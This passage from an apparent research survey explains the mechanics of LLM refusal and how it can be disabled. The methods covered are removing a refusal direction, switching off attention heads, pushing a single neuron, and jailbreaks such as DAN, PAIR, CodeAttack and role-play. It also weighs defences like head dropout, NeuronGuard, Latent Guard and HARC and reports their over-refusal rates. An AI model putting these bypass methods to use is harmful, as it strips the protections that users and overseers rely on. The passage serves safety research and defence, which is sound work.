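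However, a search can find a way to disrupt refusal that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. The researchers tested whether text could affect one of the independent directions by optimising suffixes to suppress it. The suffixes suppressed the direction and jailbroke the model on 36% of requests. But suppressing the direction was part of the goal, so the result shows that text can affect it, not that ordinary requests or jailbreaks do. The researchers also trained all their directions on the same target answers, which they had produced using the difference of means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

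### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned crime, hate speech or professional advice. Others involved incomplete requests, questions with no knowable answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treated the model as a person. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference of means from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

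In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because directions from repeated samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had a similar effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and at the strengths the researchers highlight, most directions made the models refuse more than 90% of both. Some of this similarity is inevitable, because refusal rates can't differ much when models refuse almost everything.

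The directions did affect the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treated the model as a person led it to cite its limited abilities in all 25 test cases, while a general safety direction always led it to cite safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which often cited safety even with the first direction.

Joad and colleagues looked for a component common to the 11 kinds of refusal using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. In each of three layers of Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused prompts from harmless ones for each kind of refusal. Almost 900 features appeared on all 11 lists in each layer, and the other features on the lists represented particular topics or styles. But ten of the 11 kinds shared a pool of harmless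 prompts, which may have increased the overlap.

Removing a safety direction from Gemma eliminated its refusals of test prompts about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics. For the four kinds of refusal unrelated to safety, 34% to 45% of refusals remained. The effect also depended on which prompts were used to compute the direction. On a mixed set of 227 requests that Gemma normally refused, removing directions computed from two different selections of prompts in the same safety collection eliminated 2% and 76% of refusals. Testing candidate directions matters because a difference of means does not always find one that controls refusal.

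### Do these results conflict?

The experiments of Arditi and colleagues show that each model they tested has a direction that controls refusal, but not that it is the only one. They describe their work as an existence proof. The later results contradict the stronger claim that refusal consists of a single direction, but are compatible with the weaker claim that removing one well-chosen direction can disable most safety refusals, at least in the models these studies examined.

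It is less clear whether the independent directions are separate mechanisms or different ways to disrupt one. The gain from removing several in Gemma 2 2B suggests separate mechanisms. The features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal suggest a common mechanism, but it could include several smaller ones. The two studies also had different aims. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for many ways to control safety refusals, whereas Joad and colleagues compared refusals with different causes.

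Newer models do not consistently resist the removal of their refusal directions. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models. After the removal, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher.

Reasoning models add a complication, because they write out part of the decision. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. They pushed its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning text:

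| Activations | Reasoning text | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed away from refusal | Original text kept | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written anew during the intervention | 94% |
| Normal | Reused from the intervention | 48% |

The original reasoning partly counteracted the change in activations, and the new reasoning made the model comply with nearly half the requests even after the intervention ended. Refusal therefore depended on both the activations and the reasoning text. One direction was still enough to remove nearly all refusals if the intervention also affected the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested only this model, so other reasoning models may differ.

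### What a single control point says about shallowness

A small internal change can turn off most of these models' safety refusals, and in that sense their safety alignment is shallow. Their understanding of harm may still be complex. A model could use many kinds of information to decide whether to refuse, then pass the decision on as a single signal, much as a fire alarm may have hundreds of sensors but only one wire to the bell.

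Researchers have also found single directions for language, sentiment, humour and truth, so they are not unique to safety training. The refusal direction is a weakness because an attacker can remove it while the model keeps nearly all its other abilities.

The direction's meaning is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of its effect on the model's behavior, but note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Harmful and harmless requests differ in both their content and the response they call for, so the difference between their mean activations can mix the two. Later work distinguishes a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

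Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined what information a model uses when deciding whether to refuse. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo 3 7B reduced its refusal rate on test requests from 25% to 0%, while its score on moral judgements fell only from 0.75 to 0.73.

A second experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts. It swapped activations between the two requests in each pair, first completely and then only along directions that represent moral content. Swapping along 16 such directions reproduced 66% of the complete swap's effect on moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the wider moral content seemed to add nothing. This suggests that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow signal of harm and on information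 outside the moral directions. The evidence is tentative because the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero, and OLMo refused few of the harmful requests even before any swap.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing the model's refusal direction lowered its moral judgement score from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left the score at about 0.75. Refusal in this model apparently drew on much broader moral information, but an attacker could still remove the refusal direction.

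This may be partly because refusal is decided at a position where activations vary along few dimensions. At that position, the template token just before the answer, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in OLMo, Qwen and Llama varied along the equivalent of only 9 to 15 dimensions, compared with more than 33 at positions within the text. Any information about the request has to pass through these few dimensions to affect the first word of the answer. Improving a model's judgement of harm would therefore not, by itself, make refusal harder to remove.

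## Refusal that rests on a few attention heads or one neuron

Attention heads and neurons write the refusal direction into the residual stream, so disabling the few that contribute most might disable refusal. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) traced safety to a sparse set of neurons, and *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) scored individual heads by the effect of removing them. Later work narrowed the target to about 50 heads, and then to one neuron.

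### Finding the heads that matter

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three have 1,024 attention heads and the fourth has 784. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers measured how much of each head's output lay along the refusal direction. They ranked the heads by this measure, switched off the highest-ranked ones while the model answered, and had a separate classifier judge the responses.

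Switching off a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. Llama 3 refused to explain how to poison someone's food, but gave a detailed answer once 50 heads were off. With around 200 heads off, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. The older Qwen model also began to reply that it was not sure what the user meant, in 4% of cases with 100 heads off and 46% with 200. Such replies are a sign of damage rather than recovered safety.

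More than 50 different heads may matter across all requests, because the researchers ranked the heads separately for each request, although several heads in Llama 2 ranked near the top every time. The researchers' score also ignores the sign of a contribution, so a head that pushes against refusal can rank as high as one that pushes towards it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found heads of both kinds in reasoning models.

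Studies disagree about where the important heads are. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and later layers. *ASGuard* (2025) reran the 2024 scoring method and found them scattered across early and late layers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined heads that attend to the empty reasoning section some models insert before an answer, and found the most influential ones in lower layers. Removing those heads weakened refusal more than removing random heads did. The different scores probably identify heads with different jobs, since heads that gather information about a request have to act before heads that write the decision.

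Ranking heads by a poorly chosen score can miss the relevant ones. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) ranked heads by how much attention they paid to the system prompt. Removing the top 20 reversed at most one refusal in each of three models, which had refused between 39 and 50 of 50 requests. Huang and colleagues removed more heads and chose them by the heads' outputs, so the two results are compatible.

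Refusal is concentrated in a subset of attention heads, but that subset numbers in the dozens. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the strongest head supplied 11.7% of the attention heads' refusal-specific signal and the top ten supplied 45%, but it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Neurons contributed 38% of everything written at the point of decision. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that most heads contributed little and a small subset carried most of the signal. In small Qwen models, Kwon could predict refusal from the activations as a whole but found no single component that controlled it.

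### Switching heads off during training

Jailbreaks weaken the same heads. Huang and colleagues added up the scores of Llama 2's eight highest-scoring heads, first for plain harmful requests and then for the same requests under several jailbreaks. Every jailbreak lowered the total, but in different ways. One attack nearly eliminated one important head's contribution while increasing another's. These measurements do not prove that the attacks work by disabling the heads, because the scores would also fall if something earlier in the network made the request seem harmless.

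The proposed repair is attention-head dropout. While the model is trained to refuse, each head has a 50% chance of being turned off at each step, and the software doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total unchanged. If refusal needed four particular heads, all four would be on only one time in 16. Training therefore pushes the model toward refusals that many different sets of heads can produce.

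Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on 256 harmful instructions paired with the models' own responses. They mixed in ordinary instructions, with all heads on, to preserve other abilities. Dropout rates of 10% and 30% could cause overfitting and a noticeable loss of ability. The table gives the rates of harmful answers before and after training under three attacks: AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts; SI-GCG, a variant of the GCG suffix attack; and Adaptive, which combines random search with the model's token probabilities. The last column gives refusals of harmless requests from a deliberately difficult set.

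| Model | AutoDAN | SI-GCG | Adaptive | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.2 points. Switching off heads in the trained models increased harmful answers much more gradually than before, so refusal had spread.

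It is less clear that spreading refusal across more heads caused the resistance to jailbreaks. The table compares the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same refusals with every head active. Some of the improvement may come from the extra refusal training.

### Changing a single neuron

In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) at Apple studied whether changing the activity of one neuron could defeat refusal in five Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.1 models. The models had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

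Researchers looked for neurons that responded strongly to harmful requests but barely to harmless ones, and that also affected the probability of refusal. They selected one neuron per model using one set of requests, then tested it on 100 others. The models have from hundreds of thousands to over two million neurons, yet changing that one neuron made them answer 91.7% of the test requests on average. The rate ranged from 77% for the smallest model to 98% for two others.

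The first version of the intervention held the neuron at the same value for every prompt. This interfered with ordinary answers, because the neuron is normally almost inactive on harmless text. A second version measured the neuron's natural response to each prompt and changed it mainly when that response was strong. The table compares both versions with removing the refusal direction from every layer. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

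| Intervention | Attack success | Change in MMLU | Change in GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, same value for every prompt | 91.7% | −8.8 points | −1.2 points |
| One neuron, adjusted to the prompt | 90.4% | −0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Refusal direction removed | 93.1% | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |

The difference was largest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which lost 18.2 points on MMLU under the first version of the intervention and 1.2 under the second. Most of the loss therefore came from the crudeness of the first version, and refusal could fail without most of that loss.

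The researchers did more than silence the neuron. They drove it strongly in the direction opposite to its normal response to harm. One neuron can therefore be "sufficient", as the title claims, even when refusal is spread evenly over many neurons. Suppose that 100 neurons each contribute 0.1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5. Silencing one neuron only lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, but forcing that neuron to contribute −6 lowers the total to 3.9, and the model complies.

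Disabling refusal solely by deleting neurons seems to require many more of them. Kazemi and colleagues cite NeuroStrike, an attack that deletes up to 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers, which is hundreds or thousands per model. Its average success rate was 76.9% across more than 20 models. In Qwen3 14B, Kazemi and colleagues found three neurons that could each defeat refusal, so none is the only control point.

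Still, the chosen neurons have an unusually strong effect. The same method applied to single entries of the residual stream achieved at most 45% on Llama 3.1 8B and 39% on Qwen3 8B. Single neurons can also strongly control behavior other than refusal. In three Qwen3 models, amplifying a different neuron made the models bring up suicide in answers to harmless prompts, such as a request for a short story.

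### What the neurons respond to

Kazemi and colleagues checked the four Qwen3 models that have public base versions and found that alignment had not created their refusal neurons. In the base models, the same neurons already distinguished most harmful prompts from harmless ones. In three of the base models, the neuron became active on the harmful words of the request, while in the corresponding chat models it became active at the template tokens after the request. Alignment seems to have changed when these neurons activate and what their activity leads to, rather than what they detect.

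Individual prompts suggest that the neurons track more than vocabulary. The neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responded to a question about how to murder someone, but stayed inactive at the template tokens after a question about where to find "a murder of crows". The neuron in Qwen3 14B responded to a question about strangling a person but not to one about killing a computer process.

XSTest is a broader test because its harmless and harmful questions share vocabulary. Kazemi and colleagues used each neuron's activity as a harm score and calculated how often a random harmful question scored above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The neuron in Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.97, close to the 0.98 of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built for the task. The other six neurons scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

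At its best threshold, the Llama neuron flagged 95% of the harmful questions, compared with 83% for Llama Guard. But it also flagged about 34 of the 250 harmless ones, while Llama Guard flagged about ten. The researchers chose the neuron's threshold using the same questions, which inflates its results. Even so, a single neuron's activation, read partway through the model's normal computation, worked nearly as well as a separate classifier.

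"Harm" may not be the best name for what the neurons detect. Across 20,000 passages of ordinary text, the neurons in the four larger Qwen3 models responded most to sexual or age-restricted material, while the one in the larger Llama model responded to words about organised crime, such as "conspired". Warnings and disclaimers moved several neurons in the opposite direction. Yet changing a neuron tuned largely to sexual content made a model answer many other kinds of harmful request. The model may use that neuron as a sign of restricted material in general, or a large enough change to it may overwhelm the later layers.

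### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, applied the idea behind head dropout to neurons, but switched off the most important ones instead of random ones. Their method works in four steps:

1. In each layer, a linear classifier learns to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in favour of "harmful" count as safety neurons.
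2. The model practises refusing harmful requests both normally and with those neurons set to zero.
3. A KL penalty keeps its predictions in the two conditions similar.
4. Every 200 training steps, new classifiers find the current safety neurons, so that the method also switches off neurons that have recently taken over the job.

The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way while also teaching them an ordinary task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. NeuroStrike's success rate fell from 81–89% to 2–4%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell by one to three points. When the researchers used a fixed list of safety neurons instead of repeating the search, NeuroStrike succeeded 29% of the time on Llama 3.1, compared with 4%. Gao and colleagues also report that the models withstood attackers who knew about the defence and kept searching for more neurons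 to delete.

These neuron-level attacks all remove neurons, whereas Kazemi and colleagues push the activation of a single neuron. Redundancy protects against removal because other neurons can take over, but in the example of 100 equal contributions, it does not protect against a strong enough push. NeuronGuard may therefore still be vulnerable to the single-neuron attack. Its main metrics, task accuracy and attack success, also could not detect over-refusal, which is a real risk when a model is trained to give one stock refusal to hundreds of harmful requests.

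### Three ways to train refusal

If the usual training concentrates refusal in a few components, another kind might spread it more widely. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from pairs of answers, like DPO, but needs no reference model.

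The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts based on StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT-based prompts include direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
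| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
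| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the best protection against disguised requests, but it made all three models refuse about a third of the harmless questions. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the most over-refusal and gave less protection. Reasoning helped greatly on StrongREJECT but little on WildJailbreak, where a model could reason to the wrong conclusion. In one example, the reasoning-trained Llama model judged a disguised request for misinformation to be safe and then complied.

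ORPO's low attack success may be partly due to its training data. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 BeaverTails prompts for it.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components behind refusal by swapping activations between harmful and harmless requests and measuring how the model's preference for refusing changed. In all three model families, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training. The reasoning-trained models relied mainly on neurons, and some layers contributed more than others. But the most influential layer of neurons promoted refusal in Llama and opposed it in Gemma and Qwen. The evidence that reasoning-based training produces a different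 refusal mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces the same mechanism in every family.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal to be spread out, separate from general ability, and easy to correct with small edits. No method achieved all three:

- ORPO spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, but the model over-refused. Pushing its activations away from refusal lowered over-refusal only from 31.2% to 20.4%.
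- Reasoning-based training made Gemma easier to correct. Pushing its activations towards refusal cut attack success by 18.8 points. But the model scored only 40% to 44% on the MMLU questions, compared with 53% to 55% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its written reasoning made each answer more expensive.
- In Llama, strong pushes towards refusal reduced the MMLU score to between 0% and 4% under every method, so safety and general ability were hard to separate.

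Adjusting a single attention head did not reliably correct any of the models it was tried on. In the fine-tuned Gemma model, the other heads appeared to compensate. This suggests that the first and third goals conflict, because redundancy hinders small edits by attackers and developers alike.

Nguyen and colleagues call the result a trilemma, but results from nine trained models cannot show that the three goals are incompatible in general. The test of ability was also weak. It used 200 multiple-choice questions, and the Llama models scored between 28.5% and 35.5% before any intervention, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

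### A narrow output can follow a complex decision

Reblitz-Richardson objects that being able to remove refusal easily does not show what information the model used to decide whether to refuse. Like the refusal direction, these heads and neurons may only express a decision made elsewhere in the network.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found evidence for this division of labour in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every addition to the residual stream, they converted the stream into next-token scores and subtracted the scores of compliance words from those of refusal words. They counted an addition as writing refusal if it raised this difference more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They also trained probes to detect harmful requests from each addition.

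Harm was easiest to detect in the attention heads' outputs, especially in early layers, and base models already contained this information. Neurons produced most of the refusal signal. Alignment increased their contribution in all 18 pairs of base and chat models but did not consistently make harm easier to detect. The final quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the neurons' positive contribution in the typical base model and 64% in the typical chat model.

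The two stages were also causally connected. Changing the output of earlier attention heads altered the refusal signal, and restoring the later neurons to their original values undid much of that change. The method detects refusal through likely words, which may emerge only in a model's last layers, so it could miss earlier steps towards refusal.

Other results fit this account. Kazemi and colleagues found that refusal neurons already respond to harm in base models, but Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo 3's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent in its base model. Both can be true if alignment connects existing harm detectors to a mostly new output.

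The objection therefore refutes the claim that a model's judgement of harm is as simple as one neuron. Someone who can edit the weights can still change the output directly. The earlier stages matter much more for an attacker who can only send text, because text can affect the neurons that produce the refusal only through those stages.

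## Models that recognise harm and still comply

Experiments by Weng and colleagues suggest that a network detects harm in one set of components and produces the refusal in another. An attack might break the link between them, so that the model detects the harm and answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of harm and of refusal at two different positions in the prompt. Later researchers have used this separation to explain jailbreaks, detect them and train models to resist them.

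### Sorting the model's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, which fits the template anchoring that Leong and colleagues describe. Zhao's group therefore compared the models' activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token, just before the answer.

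At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. These two groups differ in both harm and refusal, so they cannot show which of the two a position represents. The model's mistakes can, because there harm and refusal come apart. The researchers collected plain harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which group each kind of mistake resembled:

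| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Refused a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the last token of the request reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token reflected whether the model was about to comply or refuse. The researchers also examined other nearby positions. Only the last token of the request separated harmful requests from harmless ones in every model, both when the model complied with a harmful request and when it refused a harmless one.

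Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the last column. By the last template token, the model may have misjudged whether these requests were harmful and then acted on that misjudgement. The activations there would still represent the model's judgement of harm, but that judgement would be wrong. Observation alone cannot rule this out, so the researchers changed the activations.

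### Asking about harm while steering the model

The harmfulness direction is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction comes from the last template token, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations for harmless requests makes a model refuse them, so counting refusals does not show whether the directions represent different concepts.

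Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply inversion task. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that sees harm must now use an agreeable word, and one that sees none must use a word that resembles a refusal. Their two examples are requests to make a cake and a bomb:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
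|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's stated judgement from harmless to harmful and vice versa. Under steering along the refusal direction, the model generally still answered "No" when asked whether harmless requests were harmful. The researchers conclude that this steering changes the model's reply without changing its judgement.

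The task is good evidence that the two directions do different things and that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. "No" is the correct answer for the cake, but a refusal signal also makes that word more likely, so the model might say it even if its judgement had changed. The bomb example suggests that the signal can have this effect, since the model says "No" about a request it had just called harmful.

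There may also be more than one harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. A model may recognise fraud and violence in partly different ways but refuse both in much the same way.

### A detector that ignores the refusal

The refusal signal was weak overall for prompts that had jailbroken the models through adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, but the harm signal remained strong for some of them. A detector that reads the harm signal could therefore catch some requests that the model fails to refuse.

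The Latent Guard detector checks whether the model's activation at the end of a request lies closer to the harmful group or the harmless one. If it lies closer to the harmful group, the operator can cut off the answer. The same check can detect over-refusal, where the model declines a request even though its activation lies closer to the harmless group.

Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard detected 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen 2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, detected 17.8%. Across jailbreak methods, Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better, and it doesn't need a second large model.

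Latent Guard also withstood fine-tuning. Models trained to accept harmful requests stopped refusing, but their harm signal barely changed. This is plausible, because such training rewards a different reply but does not reward losing the distinction between harmful and harmless text, which Kazemi and colleagues found even in base models. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted models could therefore keep using the detector on them, although people who run a model themselves can leave it out, as with other added checks.

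### What three kinds of jailbreak suppress

Latent Guard depends on the harm signal surviving the attack, but Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that it does not always do so. They extracted both directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and then measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of three types. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR has another model reword the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as computer code.

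They also looked for harm and refusal signals in the answer, over its first 32 tokens. Here the harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful answers minus that for harmless answers, and the refusal direction is the average for refusals minus that for harmful answers. The researchers obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction. The table summarises the results for a late layer of Llama:

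| Input | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| DAN | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| PAIR | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Chua and colleagues conclude that a model that did not recognise a request as harmful can still recognise harmful content while writing its answer. They think that by then the model is already committed to answering. This fits the evidence from prefilling that models tend to continue an answer the way it began.

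The PAIR result does not fit this account well, because the model complied despite a strong refusal signal. The choice of layer may explain this. Chua and colleagues chose a layer where the harmfulness and refusal directions were clearly distinct, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose a direction by testing whether it controlled refusal, and excluded the last layers. A signal in a late layer can resemble refusal without controlling the answer. The pattern was also less clear in Qwen, where DAN and PAIR produced moderate to strong harmfulness and refusal signals before the answer.

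A more controlled experiment supports the DAN result. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, in the same grammatical form and asking for the same kind of output. They tested both requests alone and inside identical role-play instructions, in three model families. If r is the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without role-play, and d is the difference with it, the share of the original contrast that remains is

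ρ = (d · r) / |r|²

A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it is left along that direction. For example, if r is (3, 4) and d is (0.6, 0.8), ρ is 5/25, or 0.2.

When role-play overcame a refusal, the contrast stayed strong at the request but weakened at the template tokens that open the answer. Where the researchers could compare compliance with refusal, the contrast weakened more when the model complied. Adding the missing part of the contrast back at those tokens increased refusals. The weakened contrast therefore seems to help cause compliance and is not just a side effect of the role-play text.

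Chowdhury and colleagues also separately varied the role-play's persona, scenario and closing instructions. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. Testing each part of a jailbreak in isolation could therefore miss most of its effect.

### Training both signals to rise together

If some jailbreaks suppress only one of the two signals, training might make the other bring it back. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is Chua and colleagues' attempt to do this. For a harmful request, it minimises

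max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token. The margin m is 0.5. A role-play prompt might have a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. Once both similarities exceed 0.5, the loss is zero.

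For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive value of p_harm or p_ref. HARC applies the same two losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the directions extracted from answers.

Each signal has its own target, so the formula does not directly tie one to the other. They are connected through training on the same requests. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the trained layers and the layers just after them. Because the directions shift as the model changes, the researchers recalculated them every 200 training steps.

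The loss has two other terms. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The other, a KL penalty with ten times the weight of any other term, keeps the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original model's. Training changes only small matrices added to the network, which amount to about 1% of its parameters.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with six baselines, including the unmodified model. Circuit Breakers and RepBend train a model to shift its activations on harmful inputs away from their usual values, while CAST adds a refusal direction to the activations during use when a condition is met. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored answers to four kinds of jailbreak from 1 to 5, and the harm score is the average, rescaled from 0 to 1. The researchers call it an attack success rate, but it is not the share of attacks that succeeded,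 since it would be 0.5 if every answer scored 3. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, and ability is an average over five tests.

| Method | Harm score | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 |
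| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 |

HARC cut the average harm score by a factor of 4.67, and by 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B. DPO and RepBend reached lower harm scores on Llama, but they made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless questions. Circuit Breakers came closest to HARC's balance of safety and usefulness.

Part of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. On three of the four attacks, the unmodified Llama model averaged 0.492. Refusal training with the KL penalty reduced this to 0.233, and adding the coupling losses roughly halved it again, to 0.120. Coupling the signals only in the prompt also gave 0.120, and coupling them only in the answer gave 0.113. Coupling them in both places therefore made Llama no more robust than coupling them in either one alone, although it produced the lowest over-refusal. These results weaken the argument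 that a defence has to act on the harm signal that returns during the answer.

CodeAttack remained the hardest attack for HARC, which lowered its harm score on Llama only from 0.350 to 0.290. Chua and colleagues explain that their loss amplifies an existing signal, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. Adding DPO after HARC lowered this score to 0.060. On Qwen, however, the combination did worse than HARC alone across the four attacks, with a harm score of 0.260 compared with 0.133.

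The method also reduced the average harm score on larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen 2.5 72B. But over-refusal on CoCoNot, a second set of requests, rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen.

Chua and colleagues designed HARC for attackers who can only send text and tested it only against existing attacks. An attacker who knew about the method might search for prompts that suppress both signals, as CodeAttack already does. Someone with the weights could undo HARC by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 160 harmful examples.

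### Refusal that disappears after the reasoning

In a reasoning model, a long train of thought separates the request from the answer, which gives the refusal signal more time to fade. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tracked this signal with a linear probe. The researchers trained the probe on last-token activations from 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from answers to ordinary ones. They then applied it at every position of the prompt and reasoning. The probe's output, a probability between 0 and 1, is called the refusal score.

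In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in related, well-aligned models. It then fell sharply at the few fixed tokens that close the reasoning, just before the answer. The better-aligned Phi and Qwen3 Thinking models showed little or no fall. Cutting the reasoning short made the fall smaller and refusals more common, so something in the reasoning seems to contribute to the fall.

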